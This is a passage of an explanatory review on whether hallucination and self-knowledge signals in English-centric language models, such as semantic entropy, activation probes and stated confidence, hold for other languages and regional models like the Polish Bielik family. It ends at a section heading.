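# Do hallucination and self-knowledge signals found in English-centric language models hold for other languages and regional models?

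## The signals, the models and what it means for a finding to hold

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This text can be fluent but false, such as a wrong birth date or a made-up court ruling, which researchers call a hallucination. Part of the cause is statistical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after initial training on that text. Hallucinations often persist after later training because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

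Models also carry signals of which questions they can answer correctly. These signals appear in the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, in whether it gives the same answer when asked twice, and in its activations, the numbers passed between its layers while it reads a question. Most of the evidence comes from testing models trained mainly on English with English questions. Far fewer studies have looked for these signals when the question is in Polish, Bengali, Tamil or Khmer, or when the model has been adapted to one such language.

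### One question, four readings

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on 42 made-up athletes' names like "Roman Lewandowicz". This name is well-formed Polish and resembles that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski, so its form alone doesn't show that it is invented. Suppose the model is asked "Kim jest Roman Lewandowicz? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem" ("Who is Roman Lewandowicz? Answer in one sentence") and replies that he is a Polish footballer.

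The first thing to read is the probability of the reply. A model gives each token a probability conditional on everything before it, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. In the Lewandowicz reply, the name barely lowers the product, since the model is copying it. The model's doubt would show at the word for the sport, where "footballer" might get 0.3, with "cyclist" and "ski jumper" only slightly lower. For Lewandowski, "footballer" might get 0.95. (These numbers are made up.) A variant that needs less computation, which Brzezinka uses as a baseline, takes only the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

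Token probabilities have an awkward weakness. They drop when a model could phrase the same fact in many ways, even if the fact is secure. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, gets round this by measuring spread over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the procedure. They sample several answers to one question (ten in their main experiments), changing only the random seed. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment in both directions, and two answers that each imply the other go into one cluster. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that the clusters add up to one, and the score is

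$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster is used to estimate $P(c \mid x)$. Suppose that, of five answers about Lewandowicz, two call him a footballer, one a cyclist, one a ski jumper and one a rower. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of about 1.33. The maximum for five answers is 1.61, when all of them disagree. Five differently worded sentences that say only that Lewandowski is a footballer would form one cluster, with an entropy of zero.

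The clustering can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the judge separated answers giving "1998" from answers giving "1 October 1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain. The method also misses any error the model makes consistently, because five identical wrong answers score zero, just as five identical correct ones do. For other languages, the method also needs a judge that can read the answers.

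A third reading needs no answer at all. It uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has produced anything. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations while leaving the model alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest one possible. They put thousands of trivia questions to a model, store the activation vector $h$ from one layer for each, let the model answer, and mark the answers right or wrong. Then they average the vectors in each group and take the difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question gets the score

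$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer. In six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though not on school mathematics problems. It performed robustly with as few as 160 labelled questions, which is encouraging for languages where labelled questions are scarce.

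What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. Brzezinka's probe, a logistic regression, learns to separate famous names from invented ones, so its score is a familiarity signal, which indicates whether the name appeared often in the model's training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on whether the model's answer was correct. The two signals diverge when a model recognises Lewandowski but credits him with a trophy he never won.

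Brzezinka also tries a measure that needs no labels, activation dispersion. Let $a_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ in one layer and $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$ its share of the total. Two summaries follow:

$$IPR = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. If one of four neurons carries all the activity, IPR is 1 and the entropy $S$ is 0; if all four share it equally, IPR is 0.25 and $S$ is about 1.39. The idea, borrowed from physics, is that recalling something concentrates activity in fewer neurons, while making something up spreads it across more. Brzezinka clips the largest activations before computing either number, because a few neurons have very high activations whatever the question.

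The last signal is the confidence a model states when the prompt asks for a percentage along with the answer, as in "footballer, 90%". This is often the only option with commercial models that hide their probabilities. Small models do it badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Many regional models are about that size. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also count hedging and refusal as confidence signals. They point out that users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities may not help them.

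### Scoring a signal

AUROC, one of two measures that recur in this literature, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also compare any other two groups, such as famous and invented names. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences.

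The 0.5 baseline for AUROC can mislead when a study is small and reports the best of many layers. Brzezinka shuffled the labels on 84 names and repeated the search for the best layer each time. The 95th percentile of the resulting AUROCs was 0.70 to 0.74, so a score of 0.72 from a similar set-up is not good evidence of a real signal.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, and compare the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

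$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error, and lower is better. A toy example shows how much it can differ from AUROC. Two models each answer ten questions and get five right.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
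| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A ranks its answers perfectly, since every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But all ten answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.47. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A with a well-placed cut-off would suit a user who needs to filter out errors, while B is safer for one who reads the confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

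ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which is one reason some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 commercial models on 200 English multiple-choice questions. Someone who picks at random among four options and always says "25%" would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse, so stated confidence can be unreliable even in English.

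### The English finding

The result that makes the cross-language question pressing comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They asked the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, in English for attributes of about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

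Then they examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown ones. They ranked the directions by how well each separated the two groups in its weakest category, so a direction that worked only for basketball players would rank low. The top-ranked directions were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

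One check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" direction was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model and 55% in the larger one, while the "known" direction was active on 6% and 22%, respectively. The difference is real, but a detector based on the "unknown" direction would miss nearly half of the titles.

The stronger evidence is causal. Gemma 2 comes in a base version and a chat version, and Google trained the chat version to decline some questions it cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues took 100 questions about unknown names and added the "unknown" direction to the chat model's activations. Refusals in the 2-billion-parameter model rose to almost 100%. The unmodified model said that a player called Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, but when they added the direction strongly enough, it replied that it could find no information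 about him. Editing the weights so that the model could not write to that direction cut refusals sharply. They used random directions as a control. They had found the directions in the base model, so the chat training seems to have reused an existing signal.

The pattern partly reappeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Effects on refusal were weaker there and in the larger Gemma, and adding the "known" direction in Llama did not reduce refusals. Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the directions only mark improbable tokens, and found correlations with token probability of at most 0.07 on a large sample of web text. That test would need to be repeated in other languages. Polish names, for example, change their endings with grammatical case, and a signal that reacts to one extra letter in "Joordan" might also react to an inflected surname.

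A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the wrong answers of two English-centric models by whether they depended on the subject's name. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, it is making the answer up. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong, real association, and its internal states look much like those of correct recall. Detectors on Llama caught the first kind of error with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the second with only 0.48 to 0.69. A study that uses only invented names, in any language, therefore tests only the errors that are easier to detect.

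### English-centric, multilingual and regional models

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are English-centric, meaning their training text and later tuning are mostly English, even if they can handle other languages. A multilingual model learns from many languages without giving priority to one smaller language. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) places Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma-4 in this group. A regional model is built or adapted for a particular language or region, as Bielik and PLLuM are for Polish.

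Small regional models can still hold a lot of local knowledge. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that an 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.83% on a test of Polish language and culture, against 71.00% for a 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. If signals of knowledge depend on a model's training data, such a model may carry a better signal about Polish athletes than a far larger one trained on little text about them.

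Developers build regional models in several ways, often in combination. Training from scratch starts with random weights and lets developers choose all the training text, but it is very expensive. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on raw text in the target language. PLLuM's 8-billion-parameter model was made this way from Llama 3.1, and its 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral NeMo, so researchers can run the same test on the original and the derived model. Brzezinka describes Bielik as Polish-native, which is a looser term than "from scratch" because Bielik's 11-billion-parameter line started from the weights of an earlier Mistral model.

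A developer may also replace the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. English-centric tokenizers tend to split Polish words into many short pieces. A Polish tokenizer represents the same text in fewer tokens, but the model must relearn its vocabulary, and the results are mixed. In *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model scores 69.0 on the Polish part of a multilingual knowledge test with its original tokenizer and 64.2 with a Polish one. Its average over European languages falls from 64.8 to 53.9. Two 7-billion-parameter versions score about the same as each other in Polish. The tokenizer also matters when comparing internal signals across models. Famous athletes' names averaged 3.2 tokens in the two smaller Bielik models that Brzezinka tested and 6.2 in the two larger ones, so "the last token of the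 name" can be a different fragment from model to model.

Instruction tuning, the last route, trains a model on examples of requests and good replies. It may add little knowledge. In the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the base model scores 39.98% on Polish medical board examinations and a tuned version scores 43.26%. Instruction tuning shapes behaviour, including whether a model ever declines to answer, and according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense it tends to damage calibration even as accuracy improves. Two models with nearly the same knowledge can therefore respond very differently to Lewandowicz.

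### What "does it hold?" could mean

The question of whether the English findings hold in Polish or Tamil can mean any of four things, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

To test whether the signal exists in another language, researchers can fit a new probe on labelled items in that language and check whether it beats chance, adjusting the chance level for the number of layers they tried. Good controls matter more than high scores, because a probe that only has to separate famous names from invented ones may have learned to spot odd strings. Brzezinka therefore added a third group of real but obscure people.

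A signal can exist in another language but be less accurate than in English. Testing for this requires the same model and, ideally, parallel items, which are the same questions in both languages. Otherwise a lower AUROC in Khmer may only mean that the Khmer set contained questions on which right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. Even parallel items don't make the comparison fully clean, because a model that gets more answers wrong in Khmer may also make different kinds of error, and Cheang and colleagues' results show how much the kind of error matters.

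For a developer with no labelled data in the target language, the more practical question is whether a detector or threshold fitted in English works there unchanged. The score may still rank right answers above wrong ones even though the English threshold no longer separates them. For example, suppose a system declines to answer whenever its score falls below 0.75. If right answers score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 in English, the rule works perfectly. If every score drops by 0.2 in Tamil, AUROC is still 1, but the system declines everything, including the right answers. Corrections for overconfidence carry the same risk. Guo and colleagues' methods fit a correction on held-out examples and assume that later questions come from the same distribution, which may well be false when the language changes.

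A model may not act on the signal. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can score well on calibration and still make avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Gemma 2 declines some questions about unfamiliar names because Google trained it to, and Ferrando and colleagues could manually strengthen or weaken that behaviour. A regional model may not have had the same training, and refusals taught in English may not carry over to questions in Polish. The Bielik models declined to answer twice in 2,520 attempts, even though their activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly.

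## Why a model can know a fact in one language and miss it in another

When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Meta's Llama 2 answers "Toronto", although its middle layers contain the English word "Ottawa". Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced this error layer by layer in *Lost in Multilinguality*. It is an example of the cross-lingual knowledge gap, the difference in how well a model answers the same factual question in two languages. The gap complicates all the signals in the previous section, because a probe might correctly indicate that the model has the answer even when the model is about to get the question wrong.

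Such an error can begin at any of four points. The training text may not have contained the fact, or may have contained it only in other languages. The tokenizer may split the name into pieces that the model has rarely seen. The model may fail to connect the name with what it learned under another spelling. Or it may find the answer, as Llama 2 does with Ottawa, but fail to express it in the target language.

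### Learning a fact in one language

Models recall facts better when the names in them appear often in the training text, and according to *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), rare names remain difficult even for large models. Most names are rare in Khmer or Tamil text, so recall in those languages depends heavily on how much training on English text about the same names helps.

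Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this directly. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted

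$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon$$

where $N_A(f)$ and $N_B(f)$ count how often fact $f$ appeared in languages A and B. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of reading a fact in the other language, relative to reading it in the language of the question. In a model with 360 million parameters it was 0.9%. Taken literally, the model would have to read a fact about 110 times in one language to gain what a single reading in the other would give. An English–Russian model reached 1.9%, and a model with 7 billion parameters 5.9%.

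To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on English and on a copy of English in which every token had a different number, so that grammar, vocabulary and the way words split were identical. Reading a fact in the copy still had no value for knowing it in English. The value rose to 82.7% when they tied half of each token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) to its counterpart's, but only to 8.6% when they tied a fifth. Both versions split names in the same way, so a nearly total gap can arise without names breaking into unusual fragments, though such fragments may make the gap worse for a Tamil name.

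In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) found a much wider range of outcomes. They trained models of about 2 million parameters on the births and deaths of invented people, in two synthetic languages made of different sentence templates. The models recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

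Where a model fell in that range depended partly on how many facts appeared in both languages, but also on how much the language itself helped with prediction and how easy the two languages were to tell apart. If texts in one language mention certain cities more often, a model can lower its error early in training by using the language to predict the city, before it has learned any individual fact. Transfer improved when Blum and colleagues evened out these frequencies, even without translating any facts, and when they made the languages harder to tell apart. With a letter-by-letter tokenizer, models transferred more when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals. Using ten times as many events or ten times as much training made no difference.

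They could see the outcome coming in the activations. Their score compares the similarity of the same fact across languages with the similarity of examples within one language:

$$\text{Unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are activations for one fact in the two languages. The score correlated at 0.97 with cross-lingual accuracy.

These tiny models shared more across languages than Gaber and colleagues' larger ones, possibly because Blum and colleagues spelled people, cities and years the same way in both languages, so every fact had some tokens in common. In the cloned English, no tokens matched. Polish is closer to Blum and colleagues' setup because names such as "Lewandowski" are spelled the same in Polish and English, while Khmer, Tamil and Bengali are closer to the cloned English because they write names in other scripts.

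### Recognising the name

Large models show a similar pattern. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models on two sets of questions about local knowledge. One set, ECLeKTic, draws questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language and translates the questions into others. After adjusting for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question, they found accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question and source shared a script. Sharing a language or language family made no significant further difference.

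They then started each model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, this cut the difference between same-script and cross-script questions on ECLeKTic from 6.6 points to 4.1. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) put the original names into the translated questions and recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost. Names seem to cause much of the gap, though the share varies a lot with the model and the test.

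Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models can match names across languages. They asked 12 models to translate the subjects and answers of 2,619 facts between 17 languages, and separately to answer questions about those facts. The better a model translated the subjects between two languages, the more often it answered correctly in both (a correlation above 0.7). When a model got every translation for a fact wrong, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

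Matching the names isn't enough, though. Llama 3.1 8B got at least one of the four translations right in 99% of cases but answered correctly in both languages in only 60%. The other 40% must include some facts it hasn't learned in any language, but this count doesn't separate them out.

Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets after the name in the original language, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". Accuracy rose from 43% to 56% for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which learned mainly from English, but only from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B, a multilingual model. The English-centric model had evidently learned many facts that it couldn't recall when the name was in another language.

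How often a name appears in a language does not reliably predict whether facts about it will transfer to that language. Piratla and colleagues found the name of Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet Gemini correctly answers a question about the site in almost every language.

### Getting the answer out

Wang and colleagues studied the last step in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama 2, the right answer moves up the ranking from about layer 12 of 32, often in English whatever the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English word drops and its translation rises above it. For questions that the model got right in English but wrong in another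 language, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one passed it during this switch. For instance, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, the model answered The Hague instead of Amsterdam.

Their repair skips most of the switch. For each language they took questions the model already answered correctly, up to 25 per type of fact, and fitted a linear map from a late layer to the last:

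$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

For Llama 2, $n$ is 30. Replacing the model's own final layers with this map raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Translating the questions into English and the answers back did much worse, with 53.9% for Llama 2 and 28.0% for BLOOM. The map contains no new facts, so the extra right answers must have been available in the late layers. But it removed only about a sixth of Llama 2's errors, so the earlier causes could account for many of the rest.

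Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) shows OLMo 2 ranking "London" highly in its later layers but failing to produce the Spanish "Londres". *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that exploring a question through several languages improved recall in every model tested, which would not happen if the facts were missing from the models.

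Ferrando and colleagues found directions for known and unknown names in the middle layers, before the switch. A probe that reads a similar signal could therefore correctly detect whether the model has the fact and still miss an error that arises later.

### A different answer, or a less certain one?

When a model fails in a second language, it may favour a different answer, or it may favour the right one with less certainty. Piratla and colleagues call these bias and variance. Their running example is a question about the year an organisation called Kreeda Bharti began. The answer, 1992, comes from a Hindi Wikipedia page. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets it right in Hindi but often wrong in Hebrew, though its wrong answers are spread around 1992.

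In their model, a question in the source language gives each possible answer a score. These scores form a vector $z_s$ of length one, and a scale $\alpha_s$ sets how sharply the model prefers the top answer:

$$p_s = \text{softmax}(\alpha_s z_s)$$

In the variance case, the answers have the same scores in the second language but with a smaller scale $\alpha_t$, so the same answer scores highest by a smaller margin. In the bias case, the scores themselves change, and a different answer scores highest.

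If the gap between languages comes from variance rather than bias, averaging over more answers should shrink it. Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gap shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. They estimate that variance accounts for the gap on about 90% of the questions in ECLeKTic and 95% in a multiple-choice test that mixes languages. Answers in different languages also agreed more often when the model was confident in the source language, as the variance view predicts.

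The 90% figure is less reliable than it looks. For ECLeKTic, they turned the answers into vectors and compared the average for the source language with a single average over the eleven other languages. If the Hebrew answers leaned towards one wrong answer and the Japanese answers towards another, the two errors could partly cancel out in that average.

The variance explanation is also in tension with the training experiments, in which a fact learned in one language was often unavailable in the other. The difference may come from the models. Gaber and colleagues trained fairly small models on limited text, while Piratla and colleagues tested some of the largest commercial models of 2025 and say that their analysis won't apply to languages a model has never seen. Variance seems to describe Gemini in Hebrew well, but we can't assume that it also describes an 8-billion-parameter model in Khmer.

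The distinction matters for any signal based on repeated answers. In a made-up version of the Kreeda Bharti question, suppose there are five candidate years, and in Hindi the model gives 1992 a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.025 each. Halving the scale takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which leaves 0.6 for 1992 and 0.1 for each other year. Under a confident bias, the model instead gives 0.9 to 1986.

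| | Probability of 1992 | Semantic entropy | Chance that a vote of ten picks 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.90 | 0.46 | Almost 100% |
| Hebrew, variance | 0.60 | 1.23 | About 95% |
| Hebrew, confident bias | 0.025 | 0.46 | Almost 0% |

These predictions are my inference from the two views, not results from Piratla and colleagues. If gaps come from variance, semantic entropy should rise with the error rate in the weaker language and remain informative there. But a system that rejects answers with entropy above 1.0 would decline the Hebrew question, even though a vote of ten answers would nearly always be right. If gaps come from confident bias, the wrong Hebrew answer has the same entropy as the correct Hindi one, so no threshold can separate them. Comparing answers across languages would reveal the conflict but not which language was right.

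A biased answer isn't always a confident one, however. A model that doesn't recognise the name in Hebrew might guess any year in the last three thousand, and semantic entropy would easily catch that. The dangerous errors are those where a wrong answer is strongly associated with the subject, as Toronto is with Canada, or Chicago with Barack Obama in Cheang and colleagues' English example. The Toronto example alone doesn't show whether the model was confident, which would take repeated sampling to determine.

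Even a small share of questions with confident bias matters, because the model gets them wrong more often. If 90% of questions behave like the variance row and 10% like the last row, a single answer is wrong about 46% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.975$), and about a fifth of those errors come from the biased questions.

### How often models hallucinate in each language

It would be natural to expect more hallucination in languages with less text online. The largest study here found no such link. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, had 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters write long answers to about 51,000 questions in 30 languages. The questions came from Wikipedia articles in each language. A detector then marked the tokens that the article contradicted or didn't support, and they corrected its count for its known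 mistakes:

$$HR = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N} \times 100\%$$

The detector marks $H$ of $N$ tokens. Its precision, $P$, is the share of marked tokens that are real hallucinations, and its recall, $R$, is the share of real hallucinations that it marks. If it marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, the estimated hallucination rate is 8%.

The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or the share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. Models that support more languages had higher rates, but the reported correlation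 of 0.88 (p = 0.049) implies only about five data points.

Other studies do find a link. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question the passage answers, then counted replies with at least one unsupported token. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave such replies 7% of the time in English, 17% in German, 52% in Danish and 60% in Icelandic. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate ranged from 3% in English to 19% in Icelandic.

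*CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger difference. Language experts graded answers to 500 questions about Singaporean culture and passed only those that were complete and free of errors. Llama 3.1 70B's answers passed 85% of the time in English, 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil.

| Study | Task | What counts as an error | Stronger or better-documented language | Weaker or less-documented language |
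|---|---|---|---|---|
| ul Islam and colleagues, average | Long answers from memory | Share of tokens | Hebrew 16.81% | Sindhi 5.83% |
| Thoresen and Smart, 70B model | Answers from a supplied passage | Any unsupported token in a reply | English 3% | Icelandic 19% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 70B model | Cultural knowledge from memory | Any error or omission in a reply | English 15% | Tamil 76% |

The studies in the table score answers differently, so their rates can't go on one scale. A vague or incomplete answer can have few false tokens, so it may do well in the first study and fail in the third. The questions also differ. Sindhi questions come from Sindhi Wikipedia articles and Hebrew questions from Hebrew ones, and a small Wikipedia may cover better-known subjects. Zheng and colleagues translated one set of questions into every language, which makes the comparison fairer, but material about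 Singapore probably favours English.

Thoresen and Smart's task hardly involves memory, because the answer is in the passage, so an Icelandic error may come from misunderstanding the passage. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which also tests understanding of supplied text, found that the gap with English was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score and the largest gap. Poor comprehension can also affect questions answered from memory. In Tamil, over 90% of the hallucinations that Zheng and colleagues saw after ordinary tuning were unrelated to the question.

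The automatic detectors add uncertainty because they were trained on artificial errors and may be less reliable in smaller languages. Tokenizers can also inflate the count in a language whose words split into more pieces. But detector error can't explain the Tamil result, because people did the grading. Two smaller or older studies had similar findings. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) found differences between high- and low-resource languages in biographies written in 19 languages. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) found that eight models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, though their writing stayed fluent.

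Models probably answer the same question worse in a low-resource language. But Ul Islam and colleagues' result is a good reason not to predict how often a model makes false statements in a language from how much text that language has online, especially when the questions differ by language.

### Training models to recall more consistently

If facts are present but hard to reach, training should be able to improve access without adding many new facts. When Zheng and colleagues tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on facts about Singapore in English only, just 1% and 2% of the models' Tamil answers were free of hallucination. In their own method, they also bring the representations of sentences and paragraphs closer to those of their translations during continued pretraining. During instruction tuning, they train the model to reason and answer in English before replying in the target language.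 With both additions, the Tamil figures rose to 60% and 55%.

Part of that rise may come from practice in Tamil, because the method also used 3,000 worked question-and-answer examples for each language pair, none of which overlapped with the test questions. The English step alone brought Tamil to 38% and 43%. Just prompting models to reason in English first helped much less in Beibitkhan's small study, with gains of 2.2 to 4.3 points for some models and none for those trained mostly on English.

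Von Rad and colleagues compared several kinds of training on PolyFact, a set of 58,807 facts with matching multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question in all 12 languages. It earns a point for each right answer, loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and gets a bonus point if it is right in every language. On free-recall questions, which have no options, this training raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy from 24.6% to 33.0% in the languages it had trained on and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others. Ordinary tuning on the right answers improved multiple-choice accuracy but changed the free-recall scores by only +1.3 and −0.3 points.

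No method was always best. One method, which uses the model's English behaviour as a guide, did better on free recall in OLMo 2, with a gain of 11.8 points in the training languages, but less well in the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. Another, DCO, aligns the model's probabilities across languages. In OLMo 2, it raised the share of facts the model got right in all 12 languages from 1.7% to 6.4%, but also raised the share it got consistently wrong from 1.5% to 4.1%. Agreement between languages is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true, particularly after training that rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

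Von Rad and colleagues also tried continued pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly translated talks. It reduced free recall in the training languages by 7.5 points for OLMo 2 and 8.8 for Qwen 2.5, even though OLMo 2's multiple-choice scores barely changed. The researchers think it disrupted how the models generate answers more than what the models know. Developers of regional models usually train on far more text, most of it in one language, so their models may not show the same loss.

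## Whether Polish models register which names they know

Ferrando and colleagues found signals for familiar names in English-centric models reading English questions. In a study dated July 8, 2026, Brzezinka looked for a similar signal in four Bielik models, using Polish questions about mostly Polish names. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the signal separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly. Yet that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts.

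### The names and the models

Brzezinka drew up lists of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each list has 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, for 504 names in total. Questions about people begin with "Kim jest" ("Who is") and questions about cities with "Czym jest" ("What is"), and all ask for a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka screened the invented names against real people and places, though a few obscure namesakes may remain.

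Brzezinka ran every question through each model once and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. The signal looks slightly stronger at the last token of the name, but a rare string of letters can disturb the activations there whether or not the model knows the person. The end of the prompt comes several ordinary words after the name, so spelling should matter less there.

The four models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters and differ in origin. *Bielik v3 Small* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two smallest began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, were given a Polish tokenizer and were trained further on a collection of 292 billion tokens. According to *Bielik 11B v3*, the largest began as Mistral 7B, kept its tokenizer and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 7-billion-parameter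 model was made by removing a third of the largest model's parameters and training the rest to imitate the original. Any trend across the four may therefore reflect the amount of training text or the starting model as well as size.

### Measuring how widely activity spreads

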